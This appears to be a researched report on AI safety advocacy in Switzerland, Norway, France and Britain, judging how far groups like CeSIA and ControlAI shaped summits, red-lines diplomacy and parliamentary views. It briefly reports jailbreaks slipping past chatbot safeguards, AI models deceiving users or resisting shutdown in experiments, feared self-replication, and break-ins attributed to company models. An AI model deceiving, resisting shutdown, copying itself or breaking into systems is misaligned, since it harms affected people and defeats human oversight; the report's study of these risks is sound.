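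In November 2023 the Federal Council, the seven ministers who form the Swiss government, ordered a review of ways to regulate AI. It received the result, the Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), on 12 February 2025. The same day, it decided to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. Progress since then has been slow, and Switzerland still had no overarching law on AI as of 28 October 2026, according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

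A sector-by-sector approach fits a study of two sectors, but the match is weak evidence that Pour Demain influenced the decision. The office attributes the government's interest to the arrival of ChatGPT, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, any of which would have been enough to prompt it. No government reply to the study has been found. This evidence does not show that the study affected Swiss policy, although the study may have introduced Pour Demain to officials the group met again later.

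### Langsikt and the oil commandments

Langsikt's legal entity dates from 11 April 2023 and has nine employees, according to Webagent's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, a commercial copy of company data. Its stated purpose is to develop political ideas for a better and safer future, for people alive now and for later generations. It belongs to no party and may not pay dividends. Jakob Graabak, one of its founders, now directs foresight at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), an organisation outside Norway, according to CFG's *Jakob Graabak*.

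Funnelfeedr's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, another commercial database, lists revenue of 5.8 million kroner, a little over half a million dollars, without giving the year. Open Philanthropy's *Langsikt Norwegian Aid Policy Work* records a two-year grant of $484,000 for work on foreign aid rather than AI. If the revenue figure is typical, the grant covered around two fifths of Langsikt's income while it lasted. AI is one of several subjects for Langsikt's staff of nine. Tellef Raabe became its new AI expert in July 2025, according to a news item listed by SNF, a Norwegian research centre.

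Langsikt's Ten AI Commandments set out how Norway should govern data and AI. They are modelled on ten principles for newly discovered North Sea oil, which the industry committee of the Storting, Norway's parliament, wrote in 1971. The committee wanted national control over all activity on the continental shelf and a state oil company, which Norway founded a year later. *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview with Langsikt's managing director, Eirik Mofoss, by the Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE), compares data and AI to oil because they could also create enormous value, and change power and working life in ways that are hard to reverse.

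The oil comparison is politically clever because most Norwegian politicians are proud of the oil story and see it as a lesson in acting early. It is less useful as a guide to what Norway can do about AI. The oil lay under Norway's seabed, and no company could drill without a licence. The leading AI models come from companies abroad, which can leave Norway out of a product launch if they dislike its terms. Norway does control its public data, the electricity that data centres need, and the use of AI in its schools and hospitals, so commandments about those would have some force.

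The 1971 list also had the advantage of being written by members of parliament. Langsikt is a think tank, so its list needs a minister or a committee to adopt it, and an interview with an engineers' association is no evidence either way about that. In the autumn of 2025, the government emphasised growth. *Artificial Intelligence in the National Budget* (Timmermans, 2025) reports that the proposed budget for 2026 presented AI as a driver of productivity, competitiveness and welfare, and referred to estimates that wider use of AI could add up to one percentage point to productivity growth in advanced economies. Such a government will probably find Langsikt's point about value easier to accept than its point about power.

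### Getting into the room

At a conference in Zürich in spring 2026, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace held a workshop at the government's invitation, where about 40 people discussed what the Swiss summit should achieve. Two ambassadors moderated it, Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications and Markus Reubi, who leads the summit project at the foreign ministry, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). A small non-profit in London or Brussels would rarely get that much time with the officials running an event this large.

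ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) combined the participants' views with replies to an online call for input. Many contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and wanted Geneva to go beyond declarations. ICT4Peace submitted the report on 13 April to the Plateforme Tripartite, the government's consultation forum, which is open to anyone (ICT4Peace, 2026).

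Open access also means that many others take part. UVEK, the ministry that covers communications, and EDA, the foreign ministry, share the work on the summit. Their internal papers, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), record that federal offices and outside groups had made more than 80 suggestions for topics by December 2025. The draft budget set aside 14,000 francs for consulting and coordinating Swiss interest groups, and 375,000 francs for lunches and coffee.

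Sponsors can buy more direct access. A "gold" partner pays 250,000 francs or more and gets a speaker on a panel in the official programme and six places at the core summit, which is otherwise by invitation only. The ministries' brochure also offers partners access to the most influential decision-makers in the field, depending on how much they pay. A gold partnership would cost a group of Langsikt's size about half its yearly revenue. By June 2025, when the Federal Council was still deciding whether to hold the summit, IBM and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom had expressed interest in supporting it.

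Officials in a small capital also hear the opposing case from people they know just as well. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with a Swiss branch, takes the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously but objects to debates that revolve around them. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, argues that hopes of salvation and fears of extinction both draw attention away from who is responsible for AI systems. A minister who hears both this argument and Pour Demain's can easily settle on a phrase such as "human-centred AI" that offends neither group.

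### The Geneva summit

Those who say that small states matter can point to Switzerland's bid to host a global AI summit. At the first such summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, indicated that Switzerland would like to host one. He raised the idea again at the Paris summit in February 2025 and suggested Geneva in 2026, but acknowledged that the government still had to discuss it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council agreed to try to host the 2027 summit.

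There is no formal procedure for choosing the summit's host, but in practice the current host has a large say. The Swiss therefore spent months courting India, which was to hold the 2026 summit. They co-chaired Indian working groups and planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit, but President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Geneva had won, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027.

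Switzerland, a country of about nine million people, won a summit that larger countries also wanted. This was a success for Swiss diplomacy, but there is little sign that advocacy groups had much to do with it. Rösti and the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, wanted to show off Swiss AI research and business and act as a bridge between rival powers. They also feared for Geneva, because the UN's headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and American cuts were shrinking Geneva's international organisations. Their paper of June 2025 lists the canton of Geneva, the two federal universities and several companies as supporters, but no AI safety group. Switzerland would almost certainly have sought the summit without Pour Demain.

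Pour Demain has a better chance of influencing the agenda, though the June paper is an unpromising start. In it, the ministers worried about discrimination, human rights and unequal access to computing power, but did not mention loss of control. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, each summit has reflected its host. Bletchley Park concentrated on existential risk, Paris on economic and social effects, and New Delhi on development, and Digital Watch expects something practical from the Swiss. In June 2026 officials described the summit as a way to align innovation with a rules-based international order, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), an aim broad enough to include almost any topic.

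The Federal Council has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists encouraging possible initiatives and outcomes among her tasks. She may be sympathetic to advocates of a shared international laboratory for safe AI, since many of them take CERN as their model. The ministries also planned about five working groups, starting in September 2026, to prepare declarations or agreements before the summit. If one of them adopted wording on testing advanced models that Pour Demain had published first, that would be decent evidence of Pour Demain's influence.

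It is less certain that an agreement reached in Geneva would change what developers do. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. UVEK and EDA note that Seoul attracted much less attention than Bletchley Park or Paris, so companies can still make promises at a modest event. Switzerland also plans a modest event, a meeting of ministers costing about 5 million francs, compared with some 43 million for Britain's summit. But the Seoul promises were voluntary, and a host country cannot enforce them.

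Switzerland also depends on the countries it would like to influence. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a conference programme listed by C4DT, a research centre at the university EPFL, describes American export controls on the most advanced models as one of two shocks in early 2026 that made this dependence concrete. A government is badly placed to threaten an AI company if it might lose access to that company's model when American policy changes.

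### Treaties, standards and shares

Small states may have more lasting influence where rules are written than at summits, which are temporary. Schneider, one of the two moderators in Zürich, chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. Swiss advocates who convince him reach someone with more influence on international AI law than most ministers of larger countries. The treaty is fairly weak, since it exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Large states pushed for both provisions, and Schneider could not prevent them as chair.

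Geneva also has the headquarters of the main international standards bodies and diplomats from nearly every country. The Simon Institute, a think tank founded there in 2021, teaches diplomats and civil servants about the risks of the most advanced AI, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Without leaving the city, its staff can reach officials from dozens of countries, including many whose governments have nobody working on these risks. In the International Organization for Standardization each country has one vote, so Switzerland's counts for as much as China's. But companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, and a small non-profit would struggle to spare someone for years of committee meetings.

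Norway has a different asset, the sovereign wealth fund that invests its oil money abroad and holds small stakes in thousands of listed companies. As a shareholder, the fund can in principle question a company's board about safety and vote at its annual meeting, even if Norway has no AI developer of its own. The fund's stakes are too small to decide such a vote alone, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes. The central bank manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry, so a group such as Langsikt would have to persuade the ministry to change the rules. It could also make its case to the Storting, which debates the government's report on the fund every year.

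## France: from student courses to an international call for red lines

France has more influence over AI than Switzerland or Norway. It has a leading developer, Mistral, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and, in 2026, the presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. The people behind the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, started by teaching students. CeSIA has since tried to use France's influence to win an international agreement on red lines, meaning capabilities or uses of AI that governments would never allow.

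### The student association

EffiSciences is an association founded in January 2022 to get French scientists working on the century's most urgent problems. It chose AI safety, biological risks and climate change, and by mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie led its AI safety unit, which tried most kinds of student group activity. Dana, Segerie and Berthet published the results of the first year, including the failures. All the figures come from EffiSciences itself.

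| Activity | Scale | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good training camp | 2 camps, 36 participants | 16 "highly involved" in AI safety |
| University course | 3 courses, 40 students | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Its own hackathons | 2 events, about 150 students | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
| One-day training | 3 days, 45 students | No figure |
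| Self-study groups | 4 groups of five | Soon fell apart |

In total the association reached 700 students, and 30 of them were already steering their careers towards AI safety.

ML4Good did best. Two teachers take 16 to 20 trainees to a rented house in the countryside for ten days. At first the trainees program for about seven hours a day, starting with the basics and later building a small version of the kind of model behind chatbots. In the evenings they discuss the literature on AI risk, and towards the end they do small projects. The camp cost about €900 per participant, so the 36 places came to roughly €32,000, or €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. These figures probably leave out much of the teachers' time. The hackathons cost about €12,000 and produced three such people, and EffiSciences thought this was a poor use of money.

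Dana and colleagues also guessed how much AI safety work people would do in the coming months because of each EffiSciences activity. They put the two camps at 7.4 full-time equivalents. Across all activities, 43 people were doing the work of 23 full-time staff, although this included writing blog posts, helping to teach courses and studying. Dana and colleagues had the most reason to guess high, and they made the estimate soon after the events. They also advised other organisers to concentrate on a very small number of exceptionally bright or motivated people, who they said can be recognised in advance. But these are the people most likely to find AI safety without help. Even if the true figure is a third of 7.4, the camps were cheap for the amount of work they led to.

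The trainees then ran into the same obstacle as the Dutch students, because many could not find a first internship.

Former participants soon took the camp to Lausanne, and organisers in Germany ran one with French help. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme later paid for some of the camps. Segerie wrote in his 2026 CV that others had repeated the camp more than 20 times, and that hundreds of professionals had moved into AI safety careers through ML4Good and CeSIA. The second figure seems high, because twenty camps of that size would train at most 400 people, and about half of them would have had to change career unless many came through CeSIA's other teaching. He also says that former participants now work at the EU's AI Office, Mistral and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, among other places, which is easier to check.

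The university course, the Turing Seminar, consists of ten two-hour sessions and counts for credit. Segerie taught it at two of France's top research universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, and in the country's most prestigious AI master's degree. It recruited few people in its first year, partly because the best students wanted internships in France and none were available in AI safety. Its organisers still valued it because a group that teaches at those universities is harder to dismiss. In November 2024 Segerie told Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering publisher, that it was the first course of its kind in France and perhaps in the EU. He now makes the EU claim without the "perhaps" in his curriculum vitae.

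### CeSIA and its technical work

In March 2024 Segerie and others from EffiSciences founded CeSIA. Within about a year it had eight employees, three freelancers and some volunteers. Segerie put the team at seven people in 2026. CeSIA's donors included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It has not published its total budget.

CeSIA teaches, does technical research, advises on policy and runs public outreach, and it claims that these activities strengthen one another. Teaching helps it find talented people, and research gives its policy staff practical knowledge and credibility with officials. The Swiss and Norwegian think tanks have mostly specialised instead, and CeSIA admitted that it might have to narrow its focus.

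CeSIA's main technical project was BELLS, which tests the safeguards that companies put around a chatbot to catch dangerous requests, rather than the model itself. Every safeguard had a detection rate below 34.2% on at least one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules. CeSIA says it does research partly to produce "new narratives" for its talks about risk, in this case that safeguards have many gaps. It prefers to show officials failures that have already happened and leave out the more theoretical arguments about superintelligence. That is a sensible way to persuade people, but a group that picks its research for the story it will tell has to be careful about results that contradict the story.

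The OECD added BELLS to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the catalogue lists hundreds of tools, so the listing means little by itself. CeSIA also worked with the OECD on how to set numerical risk thresholds, and Segerie joined the OECD's network of AI experts in 2024. These contacts are consistent with the claim that research helps groups reach policymakers, but they came in the months when Paris was preparing to host a global AI summit, and a French group that could explain AI risk would have been in demand even without a benchmark.

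The evidence from Europe is better. The AI Office has hired evaluators to help it enforce the rules for general-purpose models. CeSIA is in the consortium for harmful manipulation from 2026 to 2028, with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and an organisation that only lobbied could not have done that work. Segerie also says that the EU's code of practice for these models contains some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word.

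Results are harder to find in France, where no official has publicly credited CeSIA with a decision. CeSIA held round tables with the data protection authority (CNIL), the cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and the national testing laboratory (LNE), and presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of the organisations that took part. It said it was advising the government on a national body to evaluate AI. France created one, INESIA, in January 2025 from four existing state bodies, including ANSSI and LNE. The government could easily have done this without CeSIA's advice, since Britain and the United States already had such institutes. The report on the expert consultation for the Paris summit of February 2025 cited CeSIA 11 times, but the summit concentrated on economic and social effects. Segerie has spoken twice at the French Senate, once in front of the minister for AI.

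CeSIA had more obvious success with the public. It advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the videos had more than three million views in a month.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Segerie was already talking about red lines in 2024. In the Techniques de l'Ingénieur interview, he named AI that carries out cyberattacks without human help, AI that makes pandemics much more likely, and AI that can copy itself. CeSIA also published a newspaper article on red lines with Bengio's support. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke at a symposium CeSIA helped organise, where the panel agreed unanimously that red lines were worth pursuing.

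Some of CeSIA's staff thought they could produce an international appeal within ten days of the Paris summit, but it took seven months. CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented it to the Assembly, and Bengio mentioned it at the Security Council a few days later.

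The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and other dangers. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The call does not specify the red lines. Its website gives examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately, but leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, because signatories could have different bans in mind.

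Some of these bans would be far more drastic than the call's mild wording suggests. Segerie and Russell published *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* on the OECD's policy site (with a disclaimer that it does not give the OECD's view). They separate bans on what people do with AI from bans on what an AI system does. A government can enforce a ban on mass surveillance against whoever is doing it, but a ban on self-replication would require developers to prove in advance that their models will never copy themselves without permission. Segerie and Russell ask whether developers of today's language models could prove this and answer, "probably they cannot". In that case the developers would have to start again with a different design, and a government that took the ban seriously would be stopping most of the industry's work.

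#### Who signed

The organisers showed drafts to early signatories and took their comments. They have not explained how they reached the former presidents, but Bengio and Russell were involved early and probably helped them reach many people. After the launch, anyone "of significant standing or achievement" could apply to sign through a form on the website, and the organisers checked each name before publishing it.

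The call began with just over 200 prominent signatories. By July 2026 it had more than 300, along with over 90 organisations, including PauseAI and the European Network for AI Safety. Among the individual signatories were Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, several leading Chinese scientists, and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. The names shown on the website include no head of a leading AI company and no serving head of government.

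The list of signatories is impressive, but the organisers have counted a little loosely. The website counts 11 "former heads of state and ministers", while CeSIA claimed 10 former heads of state in a funding application. The most prominent names include three former presidents, of Colombia, Ireland and Peru, and one former prime minister, Enrico Letta of Italy. The 12 Nobel laureates seem to include three people whose organisations won the prize, one from the chemical weapons watchdog and two from the UN's climate panel.

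The hundred names added over ten months did little for the campaign. Most were the same kind of people as the first 200, and a foreign ministry that had ignored Hinton in September 2025 was unlikely to be persuaded by another professor in May.

#### Leaving out "extinction"

After some hesitation, the organisers deliberately left extinction out of the call. They believed that mentioning it would have kept most of the former heads of state and the organisations from signing, and they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition they could get. They focused on the loss of meaningful human control, which early signatories and advisers had told them was more concrete for policymakers and the public. In their view, this loss would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so governments that prevented it would also prevent those outcomes. In Britain, by contrast, ControlAI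 asks parliamentarians to acknowledge the risk of extinction explicitly.

Many people in AI safety welcomed the call, but several were disappointed that the examples on its website did not mention superintelligence. One critic thought this should have been the most important red line, arguing that if AI systems surpassed people as far as people surpass animals, bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might do little to restrain them. Leaving the subject out might also encourage the belief that serious people do not discuss it. Segerie's side answered that the ban on self-improvement covers superintelligence, because a system would have to improve itself before it became so powerful. The critic replied that AI companies already use AI in much of their research, and that a person who only approves what the AI proposes would hardly slow it down. The organisers did not answer this,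 and the point has become harder to answer now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code.

Another reader criticised the call's historical examples. Its website cites the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s as proof that rivals can cooperate, but that treaty had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. The organisers replied that this was why they had asked for enforcement, and suggested an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The website now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, a much better example because its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks.

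A third critic doubted that a list of eminent people would change anything, and thought that pressure had to come from the streets.

The organisers were probably right about their signatories in 2025, since they had asked some of them. It is less clear whether the word frightens diplomats in general. On 16 September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed "runaway artificial intelligence", climate change and inequality as three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Since the list included inequality and climate change, he may have meant something looser than extinction.

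### The plan for 2026

In December 2025 CeSIA asked donors on Manifund for at least $150,000 to turn the signatures on the call for red lines into an agreement, and estimated that the full year would cost about $400,000. In its application, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, CeSIA set out a diplomatic calendar and warned that the call would soon lose relevance if nobody acted on it. Nine days before the deadline, the application had raised nothing. Longview Philanthropy had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, but the money had not arrived.

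| 2026 | What the campaign wanted | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| January | A state to champion red lines at the UN | Talks with diplomats from over 20 countries, by the organisers' count; no champion has come forward |
| February | Workshops at the Delhi summit and in Paris | Both took place |
| June | A G7 promise to prepare for a coordinated slowdown of AI | G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies; no such promise is known |
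| July | Red lines on the agenda of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, or a public consultation | No known result on red lines |
| September | A General Assembly resolution on red lines | No such resolution |
| December | An international agreement with enforcement | A voluntary declaration, signed by six states in November |

CeSIA also wanted AI companies to define danger in the same way. It said OpenAI treated a fivefold acceleration of AI research as a serious threshold, while Anthropic used a twofold one. CeSIA held a workshop on this in London in March with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The companies are not known to have changed their thresholds as a result.

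The application argued that CeSIA's work would make a difference because no one else would do it. Sympathetic organisations active at the UN had told CeSIA that they would not work on red lines. That made the work neglected, but these organisations know the UN well and may have thought the plan unlikely to succeed. The application also quoted Jérôme Barbier, an expert on UN diplomacy who saw a significant chance of success, and listed him as one of the project's advisers.

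On its website, the campaign says that six workshops in five countries independently arrived at the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The campaign convened the workshops itself and had already published examples covering most of these areas, so the agreement is not very surprising. In its account of progress since the launch, the campaign also says that Pope Francis has supported binding rules on AI, although he died five months before the launch.

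### What governments did instead

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published the nearest thing to a red line, a call for control of the most advanced AI models. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and Spain, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an institution that would bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Unlike a red line, such a threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a ban. The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds. France, the state in which CeSIA had placed most of its hopes, was not among the endorsers, nor were Britain, the United States and China.

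On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people, many by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists as participants leaders from eight other states, the American treasury secretary, seven AI companies, Bengio and representatives of civil society. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, and no EU official was present, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain and Japan attended but were not among the first signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed.

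The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive and improve warnings about serious incidents. Developers are to let qualified outsiders test their models and to set up ways of shutting them down (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). The shutdown promise resembles one of the bans suggested on the red lines website, but the ban would keep any model without a shutdown mechanism off the market. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

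CeSIA's funding application defined seven levels of success, from gaining insights to a UN resolution that opens negotiations. Level three included getting AI companies to sign a shared statement, so the Paris Call might qualify. Level six was a G7 statement or UN resolution that mentions red lines, and no known outcome has reached that level. The scale measures outcomes rather than CeSIA's contribution to them, so CeSIA could move up the scale through someone else's work.

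### Did the campaign move France?

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the efforts it builds on: the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' promises at the Seoul summit, the G7 meeting at Évian, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Finnish and Norwegian call. The list omits the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA ran from Paris and which 300 prominent people had signed. Governments tend to cite other governments, so the omission is not conclusive, but it is a bad sign for a campaign that hoped for official recognition.

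France called the Security Council meeting while it held the Council's rotating presidency. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave as his reasons the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, one of which hit Hugging Face, a partly French platform. He considered the danger serious enough for the Council and decided to summon the heads of all three companies. The break-ins were a classic focusing event, and the Council had already discussed AI a year earlier, so the session would almost certainly have taken place without CeSIA or the red lines campaign.

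By the campaign's account, however, France had named AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency in February 2026, months before the incidents, so the government's interest was not only a reaction to them. CeSIA had been briefing French policymakers since 2024. When an incident forces a minister to act, the minister's staff often use ideas they have already heard, and some of those may have come from CeSIA. CeSIA is more likely to have influenced the G7 priority than the Security Council, but Bengio, the AI companies and other governments were pressing France too. The G7 priority also produced little at first. An opinion piece that TV BUS published in Spanish as *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!* complained that the G7's digital ministers had treated the dangers of AI mainly as a matter of protecting minors and the environment.

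The link to Macron's defence council in October is weaker still. This council normally deals with nuclear deterrence, intelligence and major crises, but Macron devoted a whole meeting to AI. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the Élysée regarded AI as a strategic domain like space and nuclear power, with serious consequences for national security and sovereignty. The prime minister, the armed forces minister and the chief of the defence staff were due to attend, consider the risks to public bodies and companies, and then set French priorities. The meeting had long been planned, and French governments care about sovereignty without prompting. The office that prepares these meetings also oversees ANSSI, which CeSIA knows, but nothing public connects CeSIA to the agenda.

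France has moved more slowly on legislation than on diplomacy. A bill that would put cybersecurity duties on about 15,000 organisations, and possibly on companies that build AI tools, was due by October 2024 under an EU directive. In July 2026 the Commission took France to the EU's Court of Justice over the delay. The National Assembly was going to debate the bill on 7 October but took it off the agenda the day before.

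## Britain: ControlAI's briefings of parliamentarians

ControlAI uses the word "extinction" in the first sentence of the statement it shows to British parliamentarians. The statement had 125 signatures by May 2026. CeSIA, by contrast, left the word out of its call for red lines because it feared losing signatories.

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the organisation. Its first campaigns were short and dealt with the Bletchley Park summit, the EU AI Act and deepfakes. The person who devised its present strategy admits in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that ControlAI took on these campaigns partly to get its funding started. Once it had raised enough money for a longer campaign, it turned to superintelligence.

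ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff draft specific policies, explain the danger of superintelligence to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from members of parliament to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. The plan is based on the assumption that politicians neglect superintelligence because nobody has told them about it. Its originator thinks persuading them is the easiest step, because lawmakers, like everyone else, want to stay alive. He finds it harder to get their attention and to think of something useful that each of them can do afterwards.

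### From cold email to signature

Leticia García Martínez, an economist by training, leads the work with British parliamentarians. She started with no contacts in Parliament. At first she looked for politicians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Emails to strangers worked better than she expected. When nobody answered, she kept writing, because a reply often depends on an email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She reports that nobody got angry with her and that some politicians thanked her for persisting.

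A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and usually two advisers attend. Beforehand they read what the politician has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates. They open with other people's warnings, especially the one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 and its famous signatories. They can also cite Peter Kyle, who as Britain's technology secretary told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

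Next they explain how companies make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and know roughly why it works. They train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data instead, and the systems acquire abilities that nobody wrote into them. ControlAI summarises this as "AI is grown, not built". Many politicians begin to worry at this point. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls how surprised they were that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to. She illustrates this with a video of under two minutes about an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this kind of behaviour.

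The argument for regulation compares AI with other industries. An engineer has to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and drug companies and aircraft makers face similar rules. Someone who rejects the comparison has to argue either that those rules are too strict or that AI is different. García Martínez mainly worries that a politician may spend the rest of the meeting talking about bridges. A deeper problem, which a short briefing leaves out, is that engineers know how to test a bridge, but no one has an accepted test that would prove a highly advanced AI model safe. A rule borrowed from bridge-building could therefore amount to a ban in practice.

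To show that voters care, the advisers also bring recent newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep, and the results of a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned. In the poll, 79% of the British public supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

The meeting ends with a clear request to sign ControlAI's statement. García Martínez learned to mention this request early, after a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. Finally, she asks which colleagues might be interested, and for an introduction to anyone she has had trouble reaching.

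She keeps about 80% of the presentation the same from one meeting to the next and experiments with the rest. Politicians' assistants are the best audience for a new argument, because they ask more questions than their employers and say when they don't understand. She once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the meeting was already late and the queue was long, but her colleague accepted. The colleague told her afterwards that an adviser who rushes through the talking points looks like someone trying to make a sale, and she has since accepted many such offers.

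### What parliamentarians knew

Between 80% and 85% of the politicians García Martínez met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot now and then, for example to help with a speech. Their assistants knew slightly more, but one told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". People disappointed by a chatbot are unlikely to see it as the beginning of something dangerous.

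Others held assumptions that made the danger seem impossible. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop it from building a system with unacceptable risks, because that is a board's job. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against its makers. Defeatists pointed out that governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez replies that the difficulty of withdrawing a technology after its release is a reason to act beforehand.

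Few of these politicians have anyone who could look into the matter. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four assistants, slightly fewer than MPs. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, often have fewer still, and some have none. Several politicians told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

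That lack of staff makes a briefing valuable but also makes its results harder to interpret. A parliamentarian who has heard one side's views on superintelligence for 45 minutes, and has no one to check the claims, may sincerely agree and still change their mind after meeting somebody else.

### A statement with "extinction" in it

According to the statement, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It says that specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI systems.

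When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and their assistants, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. She kept the word because the experts had used it and because only a handful of people had advised against it. Her rule is to change minor details on little evidence but to require much more before giving up a central message.

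The advice was wrong, at least about British parliamentarians. But the statement's wording is milder than ControlAI's description of its campaign suggests. In the first paragraph, signatories acknowledge that eminent people have issued a warning, which is a matter of public record, but they do not have to endorse it. The claim about superintelligence goes further, but it concerns security and does not mention extinction. The only policy request is for the government to do what it said it would do. The statement does not define superintelligence or ask for a ban on it, although ControlAI now campaigns for one.

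This makes the statement a good first request. A Labour backbencher can sign it without contradicting the party, and a Conservative can use it to criticise the government for being slow. For the same reason, the signatures are better evidence of concern about AI than of support for a ban. However, over 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban in September 2026, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

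### Briefings and signatures

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed about 70 lawmakers and held eight other meetings with assistants alone. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35%, and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have little power over AI companies, 22%.

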